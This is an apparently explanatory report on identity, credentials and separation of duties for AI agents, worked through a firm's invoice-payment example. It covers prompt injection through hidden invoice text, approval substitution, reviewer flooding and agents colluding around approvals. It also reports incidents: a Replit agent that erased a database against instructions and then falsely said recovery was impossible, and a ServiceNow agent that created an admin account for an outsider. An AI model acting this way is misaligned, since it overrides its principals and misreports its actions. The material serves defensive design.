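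The objection seems right about the credential. A SPIFFE certificate works as well for the approving agent as for Tarrant's old payment program, and a new format would bring little benefit. But the company needs to record more about an agent, including its owner and model version, and it needs tokens that name the user. The two sides disagree less than it appears, because Kasselman and colleagues also want the user's name in the token and the log, and Kalyanasundaram cites an earlier version of their draft to explain how to put it there.

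### Who vouches that each agent has only one identity

"One agent, one identity" requires that no two agents share an identity and that no agent have more than one. Cryptography enforces the first requirement fairly well, because two agents that generate their own random keys will practically never get the same key. It does much less to enforce the second, because a program can easily generate many keys. SPIFFE's rule of one identifier per certificate does not prevent a program from obtaining two certificates.

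Inside a company, the registry handles this. Owen decides which agents go on it, and the issuing service refuses any program that isn't listed. But when an agent from Kessel contacts an agent at Tarrant, neither company controls the other's registry, and they may not share a login service.

Xu and colleagues propose AgentDID, a scheme that gives each agent a decentralised identifier. The party setting up the agent generates a key pair and registers the identifier on a blockchain, a shared record that no single company runs. An issuer then signs credentials describing what the agent is allowed or able to do. To verify the agent, a verifier sends it a fresh random number. The agent signs the number together with its credential, and the verifier looks up the agent's public key on the blockchain to check the signature. On an Ethereum test network, the process took seconds and cost less than a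 dollar in transaction fees.

Ramil and colleagues argue that central registrars suit agents poorly because people can copy and retire agents at machine speed across platforms that do not trust one another. They conclude that only self-created identifiers can meet their requirement of uniqueness. They may be right about the first requirement, but the second is a problem because their own threat model assumes that attackers can register valid identifiers at negligible cost. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the issuer and the party setting up the agent both behave correctly.

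In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur explained why this is so hard to avoid. He considered a network of strangers who know each other only through messages. Many such networks give the same job to several participants for protection. Suppose Tarrant accepts Kessel's new bank details only if three outside agents confirm them. If one attacker runs all three, the extra confirmations add no protection. Douceur called this a Sybil attack and showed that, without a trusted authority, it is always possible except under unrealistic conditions.

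His argument begins with how a stranger could prove that two identities belong to two different parties. The only direct proof is a task that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. He then proves four limits on what such tests can achieve:

- An attacker with fifty times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as fifty participants.
- If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can create as many identities as it likes, because it can reuse the same machine for each test.
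- If existing members may vouch for newcomers, colluding attackers can vouch for one another. Where five vouchers are enough, five attackers can introduce unlimited false identities, and so can a single attacker with six times the minimum resources.
- If members do not coordinate when they run their tests, even the weakest attacker can gain extra identities. With 100 honest members and five vouchers required, it can obtain twenty.

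The proofs assume little about the network, so they apply to AI agents as well as to the file-sharing systems Douceur had in mind. If anything, the problem is worse with agents, because one person with a cloud account can start a very large number of them.

A system without an authority can instead make each identity expensive. Ramil and colleagues tie every agent to a responsible person and require collateral, money that the owner loses if the agent does harm. This could work if the collateral is large compared with what an attacker could steal. A fee of under a dollar, like AgentDID's, would not deter a thief who wants £18,400, but a deposit of £20,000 for each agent would also keep out most honest companies. Somebody also has to confirm that the responsible person is real and has not registered under several names.

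Systems that appear to have no authority often depend on one. Douceur gives the example of a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the organisation that allocates them. With decentralised identifiers, the verifier still has to decide which issuers to trust. Kalyanasundaram expects verifiers to use shared lists of acceptable issuers, but says companies have yet to work out how to create and maintain them. In China, the state may take on the job of deciding which issuers to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that the country's internet regulator has called for a central platform where anyone dealing with an agent could look up its developer, capabilities and compliance certificates.

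An authority also has to check for itself that each party receives only one certificate. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gives no method for this, and that in practice it takes a manual or in-person process, which can be slow and expensive. Tarrant has only four agents, so Owen can easily see whether a request for a new agent is really a second identity for an old one, but a company with thousands of agents would struggle to do this.

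It would help to have a person approve each kind of agent, as Owen did for the reader agent, and let software handle only the copies. Agents should also not be able to add entries to the registry. An agent on ServiceNow's platform showed the risk when it created an administrator account for an outsider.

### Products and standards in late 2026

Large cloud companies now sell agent identity as a product, including Microsoft, whose Entra offers agent blueprints. According to Bengio and colleagues, Google Cloud's Vertex AI Agent Engine gives each agent its own principal and ties it to a trusted environment, so a stolen credential should not work anywhere else. Alibaba Cloud offers a service that covers an agent's identity from prototype to deployment. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs every web request it sends so that websites can confirm the request came from that agent, and Cloudflare checks such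 signatures for the sites that use it. Engineers from Amazon Web Services, Okta and OpenAI helped write the draft by Kasselman and colleagues.

Otsuka and colleagues found that products in this market use incompatible credential formats, trust different authorities and represent delegation differently. A company that uses two clouds may therefore have to register the same agent twice, giving it two identities. Kasselman and colleagues suggest keeping one primary credential and exchanging it for a temporary one whenever another system needs a different kind. The company would still have to make sure it could trace both systems' logs to the same agent.

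The standards vary widely in maturity. SPIFFE lists its certificate format as stable, and OAuth token exchange has been through public review and is on the IETF's standards track. The documents written for agents are much newer. The IETF's working group on workload identity adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it in September 2026 with its own version. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which could still change a lot. The July version adds little on security and mostly refers readers to the standards it builds on. The proposals from Carleton, McGuinness, Prasad and colleagues, and Ni and Liu are also drafts, which expire after six months unless renewed.

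In the United States, NIST (2026) took comments on its concept paper until 2 April. It has since published a summary of the comments, opened an online resource hub and begun accepting feedback on a rolling basis. The next formal step is a draft description of the project, which Galluzzo says will include a practical demonstration. Companies will therefore have to wait for detailed instructions from NIST.

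The OpenID Foundation, which maintains the standard behind many "log in with Google" buttons, has focused on delegation. According to Bengio and colleagues, its position is that agents must act openly on behalf of a user instead of posing as that user. Otsuka and colleagues object that the foundation's approach relies on asking the user for consent, often by phone notification, which cannot keep up with agents. This is a serious problem if Ruth has to approve every invoice the reading agent opens, but much less serious if she only has to approve a few large payments a week.

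## Preventing an identity from being copied

The approving agent's signature is useful evidence only while no other program can use the agent's key. A thief could steal the key, but good defences against that exist. Someone could also copy the agent, including its code, prompts and settings, and run the copy elsewhere. Nobody can reliably prevent copying because an agent is a set of files, but a company can make sure the copy gains no authority.

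### Tokens that work for only one holder

An agent has to send its OAuth token to every service it calls, so a bearer token can leak from any of them. An intruder who compromises the warehouse database could take the reading agent's token and try it on the mail server. Limiting each token to one service through its `aud` entry should prevent this, but *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, a standard by Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), notes that many companies find such limits too cumbersome.

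DPoP makes a stolen token useless by itself. The drafting agent generates a key pair and uses the private key to sign its request for a token. The login service puts a fingerprint of the matching public key into the token. From then on, the agent must attach a newly signed proof to every request. The proof includes the public key, and its contents might be:

```
{
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://payments.tarrant.example/drafts",
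  "iat": 1796205660,
  "jti": "k7Qm2xV9tRz4bLp8",
  "ath": "<hash of the token>",
  "nonce": "<value from the payment service>"
}
```

- `htm` and `htu` are the type of request and the address it goes to.
- `iat` is the time at which the agent made the proof.
- `jti` is an identifier that the agent uses only once.
- `ath` ties the proof to one particular token.
- `nonce` is an optional, unpredictable value that the payment service supplied shortly before.

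The payment service checks the signature, then checks that the public key matches the fingerprint in the token. A thief who has only the token can't produce a valid proof.

A thief who also intercepts a proof can reuse it only at the same address, and only for the seconds or minutes that the service accepts it. The service can also record each `jti` and reject repeats, but this is harder when several servers handle requests without sharing their records.

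The DPoP proof doesn't cover the body of the request, which contains the payee and the amount. DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to protect them. For payments, it would be safer for the agent to sign the whole request, as Kasselman and colleagues recommend for connections that pass through a proxy.

Mutual TLS can also make a stolen token useless on its own if the login service ties the token to the agent's certificate. It protects the request body too, at least until the request reaches a proxy.

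Google Cloud uses both methods. According to its *Agent Identity overview*, each agent's certificate lasts 24 hours and renews automatically. The agent uses mutual TLS to reach Google's gateway and DPoP for interactions beyond it. An intruder inside the environment where the agent runs could still use the agent's tokens.

Services outside Google's cloud may not accept bound tokens. If Kessel's ordering site takes only an API key, Google's credential manager stores the key securely, but the key still works for anyone who obtains it. In one configuration, the gateway decrypts users' credentials itself, so the agent never has them. That seems the best option for a service that doesn't accept bound tokens.

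### Where to keep the private key

A thief who copies a folder containing both the token and the private key can use them as easily as a bearer token. So bound tokens would have stopped the thieves who used Drift's tokens only if Drift had kept its keys where the thieves could not reach them.

One option is to keep the key in hardware. A security chip can generate a key and sign with it on request without letting anyone export it. Some processors offer an enclave, a protected area that even the machine's operating system can't read. With either, someone who steals the approving agent's disk or a backup does not get the key.

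An attacker who can run code inside the agent doesn't need to extract the key. Fett and colleagues explain that such an attacker can request new proofs for as long as the agent is online, then send them with the token from a different computer. The payment service would accept these requests because the signatures are genuine.

Shutting down the approving agent's server would stop new signatures, but the attacker might have collected some in advance. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who creates future-dated proofs on a bank computer and takes them home, where the bank's audit controls don't apply. The nonce prevents this because nobody can sign a value the service hasn't issued yet. A service that doesn't use nonces should at least accept only short-lived tokens, since each proof works with just one token.

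Hardware storage therefore limits where and for how long an attacker can sign, but not what they can sign. It also helps an investigator decide whether a bad approval came from a thief or from Tarrant's own agent. If the key can't leave the server, someone or something on that server must have requested the signature, even if the payment request arrived from an unfamiliar address.

A separate program can also hold the key and sign for the agent. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a security layer that sits between an agent and everything it uses. Its local component, the kernel, generates the agent's key pair. The agent never receives the private key, only a handle it can use to request signatures. A central registry signs an identity card that ties the public key to the agent's developer, its code, the company running it and the setting in which it runs. The kernel can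 keep the key in a file, in the operating system's key store or in a hardware enclave.

When two agents connect, their kernels check their identities and issue a token limited to the permissions both agents have. When an agent starts a sub-agent, the kernel gives the sub-agent its own identity, with permissions and a lifetime that do not exceed its parent's.

A security chip normally signs whatever data it receives, but a separate program can check the action first. AgentKernel compares each tool call with the agent's permissions and the tool's declared permissions. If an intruder in the reading agent tried to make a payment, AgentKernel could block it, because that agent isn't allowed to make payments. An intruder in the approving agent would be harder to stop, because approving payments is that agent's job and a request to approve a bad one could look normal.

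Separating the check from the agent matters because code running in the same process can often interfere with it. Zou and colleagues criticise Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit for running its main policy engine inside the agent's own process. Their own design works only if the agent has no other way to reach its models, tools and storage. If someone leaves an old API key on the server, the agent can use it without going through the kernel.

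The argument for AgentKernel is based mainly on its design. Zou and colleagues have not yet measured its speed or its resistance to attack under realistic conditions, and leave formal proofs of its guarantees to later work. They also acknowledge that anyone who stole the registry's signing key could forge identity cards for any agent.

NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025) describes how the attackers behind the SolarWinds compromise, discovered in 2020, forged login statements to bypass second-factor checks. In another case, attackers used a stolen signing key to create tokens for government email and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. The key should not have worked on government systems, but the software that checked the tokens accepted it.

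Key-bound tokens offer no protection if someone steals the login service's signing key. The thief can create a token in the approving agent's name and bind it to their own key. Tarrant therefore needs to protect the signing key more carefully than any single agent's key.

### Tying the agent to its key

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) comes closest to making the agent itself impossible to copy. It describes a small neural network whose weights are calculated from its private key. The network runs on a test version of the Solana blockchain, which checks at every step that the weights still match the key. The network ran for 2.36 days without a rejected step, and when Suzuki substituted a different network, the blockchain rejected it.

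This prevents someone from swapping in another network under the same identity, but it does not prevent copying. Anyone who obtains the key can calculate the same weights, and in Suzuki's control test, agents with the same key behaved identically. Suzuki therefore assumes that the key is stored safely, which the method itself does not ensure. The method would also be hard to apply to Tarrant's agents, because Suzuki's network has 416 weights that are effectively random and never change, whereas a language model depends on weights learned in training to be useful.

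The shared record is the more useful part of the design for a company. Each step has to follow the last one on the blockchain, so if two copies of an agent tried to take the next step, only one could succeed. Both copies would still exist, but they could not build separate histories under one identity.

### When an agent forks

Companies routinely copy agents. Tarrant runs forty readers at quarter end, keeps backups, and may run old and new versions side by side during an update. Some agents also rewrite their own code and produce several candidates for their next version.

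If a stranger copies the reading agent onto a rented server, attestation should stop the copy from getting a credential. It does less about copies that the company or the agent makes, because each of these can look legitimate. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, propose rules for dividing authority among such copies. They distinguish:

- the body, which is the agent's content, such as its code, choice of model and security settings;
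- the generation, which is one authorised lifetime of a body, with its own sequence number and a record of the generation it came from;
- the allocation, which is what that generation may do, including its permitted actions, its budget and its share of the programs that may run at once.

Two identical copies have the same body but are different generations. Leaving out some technical fields, the identifier of a generation is:

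`ID = H(original grant, sequence number, parent, ancestors, body)`

The hash function H turns its input into a short, practically unique fingerprint. The system never reuses a sequence number, so even two copies with identical files get different identifiers.

Suppose Tarrant has a buying agent that may spend 100 units on stock and run as one program at a time. The agent forks into two copies. If a simple check only compares each copy with the original's limits, both pass and each receives the original grant. Together they can now spend 200 units and run as two programs, although neither has exceeded its own limits.

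Zhu and Wang's protocol instead retires the original and divides what it has left, for example into 60 units for one copy and 40 for the other. If the original had already spent 25 units, the copies would have only 75 to divide, perhaps as 45 and 30. A central record, which the paper calls a ledger, enforces this rule after every change:

`total spent + budgets remaining to active copies ≤ original grant`

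Here the total is 25 + 45 + 30 = 100. If the copy with 45 units then forks into copies with 30 and 15, the total is still 25 + 30 + 15 + 30 = 100. An agent therefore can't gain anything by forking repeatedly.

Copies of an agent can also combine their permissions. One copy of the buying agent might keep access to confidential supplier prices, while the other can email outsiders. Together, they could send the prices to a competitor, even though nobody authorised that. The protocol therefore requires one current authorisation to cover the whole action, including the data and its destination.

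Zhu and Wang's prototype doesn't let two active copies hold the same permission, which would be awkward for Tarrant's forty readers because they all need access to the invoice folder. Owen could define a separate permission for each batch of invoices, but that would be tedious. The theory behind the prototype allows several copies to share a permission as long as the ledger counts the holders, and a company would probably need that version.

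Dividing a budget can also leave part of it with a copy that doesn't need it. If one copy uses all 60 of its units while the other still has 35, the protocol cannot merge the two budgets again. For read-only work, the protocol adds a lot of complexity for little benefit. It makes more sense for spending, where duplicating a grant would double the money that can be spent.

### Replacement and rollback

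When Tarrant updates the approving agent, the old version must lose its authority and the new one gain it. If these are separate steps, a crash between them can leave both versions able to approve payments, or neither. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, the ledger makes both changes in a single transaction, so either both happen or neither does. Someone independent of the new version must certify it before the transaction.

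To test this, Zhu and Wang stopped the program at 16 different points while it was saving a replacement. After restarting, it recovered the complete old state 12 times and the complete new state 4 times. It never ended up with both versions active or with neither.

Restoring an old version of an agent can also restore an outdated record of its spending and permissions. Suppose version 1 of the buying agent spends 70 of its 100 units, and version 2 takes over the remaining 30 and spends 20. Version 2 then starts ordering the wrong valves, so Owen restores version 1 from a backup. The restored files are identical to the originals, so a system that identified agents by their files would find version 1's old record, which shows 30 units left when only 10 remain. That record might also include permissions that Tarrant has since withdrawn.

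The restored agent therefore becomes a new generation with a new sequence number, even though its body is old. It needs new approval and can receive at most the 10 units that version 2 had left.

Tarrant can update an agent without renaming it. It can keep "payment-approver" as the permanent name in the agent's certificates and add a generation number beneath it. An auditor could then follow the role over several years and still see which version approved a particular payment.

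### What the evidence supports

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 32 decisions whose correct outcomes they had set in advance, 14 to allow and 18 to refuse. Most involved changes to an agent's code, model or other parts, and the rest involved events such as forks, replacements and rollbacks. They ran every decision twice, once through direct calls to the ledger and once through a message system. All 64 runs gave the expected answer. Because both routes led to the same ledger, their agreement shows that the requests arrived correctly but doesn't test the rules a second time.

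Zhu and Wang also tried simpler rules on the same decisions. A rule that refused every change to an agent's files got 18 right, since it blocked every violation but also every harmless update. A rule that checked each new version separately against a fixed limit got 29 right, nearly as many as the full protocol, but one of its three mistakes was to let a fork duplicate its parent's authority. The scores don't show how often companies would meet such cases, because the researchers chose them to expose particular faults.

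In two further tests, the researchers connected the ledger to existing software for agents that change or reproduce themselves. One test used the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code. The ledger activated the changed agent and refused a request from its predecessor. However, the researchers had written that change themselves, so nobody has yet shown that the protocol can keep up with an agent that rewrites itself freely.

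The paper also proves that the budget rule holds for any sequence of forks, replacements and rollbacks, given ten assumptions. The most demanding is complete mediation, which means every action with an outside effect passes through the check that enforces the rule. If the bank also accepts instructions from Tarrant's old payment program, a copy of the buying agent could spend money through that program without the ledger recording it. AgentKernel depends on the same condition, which is hard to meet in a company with twenty years of old software.

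The ledger must also be trustworthy, so it has to process changes one at a time, keep its records permanently and stay out of the agents' reach. If required information is missing, the ledger rejects the action. This is the safe choice for payments, but it means an outage stops every agent that depends on the ledger.

Finally, the protocol assumes that something else authenticates the caller. The prototype doesn't check whether a caller holds a private key, so a real deployment would need key-bound credentials. Otherwise, a thief could pose as the current generation of the buying agent. The ledger would at least limit the loss, because the thief and the real agent would spend from the same balance.

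### Noticing a duplicate

A copied credential often becomes noticeable when two parties use it. The IETF's 2025 OAuth security guidance describes a way to detect this for refresh tokens, the longer-lived tokens that programs exchange for new access tokens. With refresh token rotation, the login service issues a new refresh token at every exchange and cancels the old one.

Suppose a thief copies the reading agent's refresh token at 9:00 and uses it at 9:10. The thief receives a new token, and the agent's copy stops working. When the agent tries to use its copy at 9:30, the login service detects that the token has already been used, which means two parties have had it. The service can't determine which one is the thief, so it cancels the thief's new token as well, and the real agent has to get fresh authorisation. By then the thief has had twenty minutes of access. If the real agent had been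 retired and never requested another token, the theft might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

A service can get a similar warning by requiring each agent to number its requests. If it receives two requests numbered 418 with different contents, the agent's identity may have been copied. The `jti` in a DPoP proof is less useful for this because it reveals only reused proofs, and a thief who has the private key can make new proofs with new identifiers.

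Ordinary faults can set off these alarms too. The reading agent might crash after the login service sends a new refresh token but before the agent saves it. When it restarts, it presents the old token, just as an agent whose token had been stolen would. An agent restored from a backup may repeat request numbers it used the day before, and an agent that gets no reply may resend the same request.

If an agent sends exactly the same request again under the same identifier, Zhu and Wang's ledger returns the original receipt and charges nothing more. If the contents differ, the ledger refuses the request. This stops a lost reply from causing a second payment, and Owen needs to investigate only the conflicting requests.

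If copies of an agent share a credential, scaling causes more false alarms than crashes do. Forty readers sharing one refresh token would constantly invalidate one another's tokens, and an administrator would soon turn the alarm off. If each copy has its own credential, using the same credential in two places at once becomes suspicious. Similarly, if Tarrant normally lets old and new versions overlap for an hour during an update, a stolen copy of the old version can go unnoticed during that hour. If the switch happens in one transaction, any later request from the old version is worth investigating, though it may just come from a process that nobody shut down.

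None of these methods can detect a copy that its holder has not used. They also miss an intruder who requests signatures through the real agent, because the intruder uses the agent's current token and next request number, leaving no duplicate to find. NIST observes that in many real cases of token theft and forgery, investigators had only account activity and logs to work from. Blocking the approving agent's credential as soon as a conflict appears seems worthwhile, because a delayed payment costs less than a stolen one. For a reading agent, Tarrant could reasonably replace the credential and let the work continue while someone checks the logs.

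## Separating the agent that writes an action from the one that authorises it

Identity checks can show that the drafting agent wrote a payment, but not that Tarrant should make it. Tarrant therefore requires a second agent, the approving agent, to agree before any money moves. Companies divided work this way long before they had computers, and two papers did much to bring the practice into computer security.

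In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed separation of privilege among eight principles for protecting information. A lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key, because different people, organisations or programs can each hold a key, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it.

David Clark and David Wilson wrote about commercial systems in 1987, using an example close to Tarrant's business. A purchase has four steps: authorising the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. A person who could do all four could pay an invented supplier for goods that never arrived. Clark and Wilson's basic rule for separation of duty is that anyone who can create or certify a procedure for changing the company's records "may not be permitted to execute it".

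An agent decides many of its steps while it runs, so the rule has to cover each action as well as the program. The drafting agent can write any payment, but it has no credential to make the payment service execute one. The rule also applies to people. Owen can change the approving agent's instructions, so he shouldn't be able to submit payments himself.

Telling an agent to ask for approval doesn't create a separate authoriser. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) instructed three language models to get explicit approval before any dangerous operation, but they allowed 78% of the dangerous operations. Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent working alone would grant its own request. One model treated the words "please execute this" as the approval.

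A second party also needs the power to stop the action. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) contrasts a gate with an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action goes ahead. At Tarrant, the payment service is the gate.

### One payment, step by step

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture for programmers, gives a sequence that works for the Kessel invoice. The drafting agent starts by writing out the exact payment:

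```
{
  "operation": "pay_supplier",
  "payee": "Kessel Valves",
  "account": "<Kessel's account number>",
  "amount": "18400.00",
  "currency": "GBP",
  "pay_on": "2026-12-04",
  "invoice_sha256": "<hash of the invoice>",
  "preconditions": {
    "invoice_paid": false,
    "supplier_record_version": 7
  }
}
```

The rest then happens as follows:

1. The payment service stores a copy that no agent can edit, and computes its hash.
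2. The approving agent fetches the purchase order, the delivery record and Kessel's account number from the systems that hold them, and compares them with the stored payment.
3. If everything matches, the approving agent signs an approval. It contains the hash, the approver's name, an expiry time and a number that works only once.
4. On Friday, the payment service hashes the stored payment again and compares the result with the approval. It also checks that the invoice is still unpaid and that nobody has changed Kessel's record.
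5. The payment service pays, marks the approval as used and keeps a receipt. The receipt names the approver and includes the hash and the bank's transaction number.

Leaving out any part of this gives a hijacked or careless agent a chance to do damage. For example, if the drafting agent asks for approval to "settle the Kessel account" without writing out the payment, the approver is agreeing only to a goal, and the agent could choose the payee and the amount afterwards. UT Austin cites a July 2025 case in which an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database holding records of about 1,200 executives. Its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing, but the agent still had working credentials for the database, and no person saw the exact command before it ran.

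If the approval doesn't contain the hash, the drafting agent can get approval for £18,400 and then change the amount to £81,400. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested approvals that covered a whole session instead of one action, and such substitutions succeeded every time. European rules for online payments already guard against this by requiring the code a customer enters to be linked to the amount and the payee, so changing either one makes the code invalid.

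The hash also has to cover what will run. Jing's first version hashed only the description of the intended action, so an attacker could get a harmless file approved and then swap in another. Rechecking the file's exact bytes just before running it raised the share of such tampering blocked by the system from 61% to 90%. *L3M* (2026) describes a system for agents that extend themselves, and it applies the same principle to code. No party both writes a program and runs it, and each approval specifies the exact bytes.

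A web page can also swap the recipient after the user clicks "Approve". *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a page that shows a legitimate recipient until that click and then rewrites a hidden field. The proposed defence records the approved recipient and amount, and compares them with the request as it leaves the browser.

The approving agent needs its own evidence because a hijacked drafting agent can describe a bad payment as a good one. Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 current language models to act as approvers. In one test, a user had asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent secretly added a blind copy to an attacker. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's description of it, but refused it when they read a summary that separate software had produced from the email itself. Across all the attacks, the models caught 30% when they read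 the agent's description and 98% when they read the independent summary.

With the independent summary, the models also refused 16% of harmless requests. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, which used placeholder text instead of a real message. Without the refusals this caused, the figure would have been about 2%.

The single-use number prevents replay. Without it, a drafting agent could reuse one genuine approval to have Tarrant pay Kessel £18,400 every week. Jing's system at first allowed approvals to be reused and blocked only 78% of replay attempts. It blocked all of them when each approval could be used only once.

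The check on Friday is needed because two days have passed since the approval. Ruth might have paid the invoice by hand on Thursday, or Kessel might have cancelled it. In either case, the payment would be wrong even though it still matched the approval. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reports that some agent frameworks skip this check.

Without a receipt from the payment service, Tarrant would have to rely on the agents' own accounts of what they did. After the Replit agent erased the database, it falsely told its user that recovery was impossible. Receipts can also go missing. When Jing had two programs write to the same log at once, nearly 10% of the records disappeared, and with eight programs the loss reached 31%. Making the programs take turns fixed the problem.

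### Why two identities may not be two judges

Giving the drafter and the approver separate names and keys stops either one from signing as the other. It doesn't guarantee that their decisions are independent, because they may have the same owner, run on the same model, follow similar instructions or read the same poisoned document.

Zhu and Wang describe an extreme case, which they call self-certification. An agent proposes a new version of itself, and several certifiers with different names approve it. But all the certifiers share the agent's control root, the party that ultimately controls them, so one party can produce what look like several opinions. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, the ledger that divides budgets among copies also looks up each certifier's control root in a fixed register and rejects any certifier that shares the proposer's.

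Tarrant falls short of this standard because Owen runs both the drafting agent and the approving agent. An attacker who took over his account could rewrite both agents' instructions. Tarrant could fix this by putting its internal auditor in charge of the approving agent and making sure Owen can't change it.

Tarrant should also check what the approving agent can do alone. *AuthorityLens* (2026) points out that a new agent can either replicate existing authority or separate it. If the approving agent could also draft payments, it could draft and approve one alone, and Tarrant would have added a way to lose money. An extra agent adds protection only if a payment needs its agreement and it can't make the payment by itself.

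Poisoned input is harder to deal with. Even if the approving agent fetches the Kessel invoice directly from the mail server, as it should, it reads the same hidden instruction as the drafting agent, because the white text is in the original. It would be safer to have ordinary software compare the account number with the one in a supplier record that existed before the invoice arrived.

The benefit of a second judge depends on how many of the author's errors it misses:

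`wrong payments made = author's error rate × share of those errors the authoriser misses`

Suppose the drafting agent gets 100 of every 10,000 payments wrong. If the approving agent judges independently and misses 10% of those errors, 10 wrong payments go through. If it tends to make the same mistakes as the drafting agent and misses 80% of them, 80 go through. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why an ordinary accuracy test can mislead. An approver might catch 90% of the bad payments that a tester invents but only 20% of those that the drafting agent writes.

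Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such question.

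Kohli used a standard formula to convert the correlation between errors into a number of independent votes:

`independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)`

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Kohli's figures also imply that a typical model was wrong on about 32% of all questions, but on about 59% of those that another model got wrong. Difficult questions explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

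Some of Kohli's models are now old, but more recent work finds the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time, on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a different kind of automated judge and also finds correlated errors, even with the vendors' more advanced models. People's errors seem less correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

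None of these tests involved approving payments, so they can't give the miss rate for Tarrant's approver. Tarrant could estimate it by collecting payments that the drafting agent actually got wrong and measuring what share the approving agent accepts. Choosing a model from another vendor is still worthwhile, but it probably helps less than the change of vendor suggests.

Agents can also undermine the split by working together. According to an industry analysis quoted by Jing, people can't approve their own requests, but agents "can, by routing through each other." For example, the drafting agent might persuade the orchestrating agent to tell the approving agent that Ruth has already checked the payment. Clark and Wilson knew that separation of duty fails if people conspire, and suggested choosing the participants at random so that conspirators couldn't count on being paired. Random selection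 would help little at Tarrant if every candidate agent ran on the same model and obeyed the same hidden text.

There is little evidence on how often agents collude over approvals, and Jing's tests don't cover collusion. Tarrant can at least make collusion harder by having the approving agent receive payments for approval only from the payment service and ignore messages from other agents.

### A person, a second model or a fixed rule

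A person is less likely than a second model to share the drafting agent's mistakes, but may still approve actions that go beyond the user's request. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40% of the time.

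Approval varied widely by action, with 88% of these participants letting the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight and 21% letting it announce publicly that the user was travelling. They spent less than two and a half minutes on the decisions on average, so tiredness is unlikely to be the main explanation. Many may have found the extra actions useful. The study was also a simulation, so mistakes had no real consequences for participants.

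When approval requests keep coming, people tire and start to approve them by reflex, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls approval fatigue. The way companies build these systems encourages it. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most of the 15 deployed systems that pause for approval do so for individual commands or calls.

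Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. Others turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action.

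Asking a reviewer for approval more often can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer who gets hundreds of requests is more likely to approve a malicious one than a reviewer who gets five. An attacker can exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests. Kodathala and colleagues limited how many requests an agent could send, but flooding still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials. They tested a simulated human approver, not real people.

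Even an attentive person can lack the context to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed may not be in the action itself. An agent's request to update Kessel's contact email looks routine unless the person reviewing it knows that Tarrant confirms new bank details by writing to that address.

A second model can read every invoice without getting tired. It can also be very good at comparing a clear description of an action with the original request, as shown by the models that caught 98% of attacks in Kodathala and colleagues' test. Those models did worst when the attacker had substituted something plausible. Shared errors are likely to matter most in judgements of that kind, such as whether an unusual delivery charge is reasonable.

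A fixed rule is ordinary software that makes a predefined check, such as whether the account number on a payment matches the one on file. Instructions hidden in white text can't change the check, and the same input always gives the same result. Jing's system used fixed rules to decide which commands an agent could run. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 98% with no controls to 31% with the rules and related checks, and then to 8% when Jing added a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach on the computer. The rules missed many attacks because the same harmful command can be written in many ways. A payment has only a few fields, so fixed rules should work much better for payments.

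*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) warns that an agent which falsifies the facts given to a fixed rule gets a "deterministic and false verdict". The rule at Tarrant should therefore look up Kessel's account number itself. The drafting agent also mustn't be able to edit supplier records, or it could change the account on file before drafting the payment. The model in the same work keeps the rules where agents can't alter them and requires two people to sign off on any change.

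However, people may not write useful rules. Some of Yan's participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and 114 of their 140 rules were "ask", which left the decision for later. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided on every action.

For Tarrant, the best arrangement is probably to start with a fixed rule that rejects any payment whose account, amount or order doesn't match. The approving agent can then check the remaining payments for anything odd. It can refuse a payment but can't override the rule. A person should decide on new suppliers, changed bank details and unusually large amounts, which are rare enough for each to be reviewed carefully.

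### When the split is worth its cost

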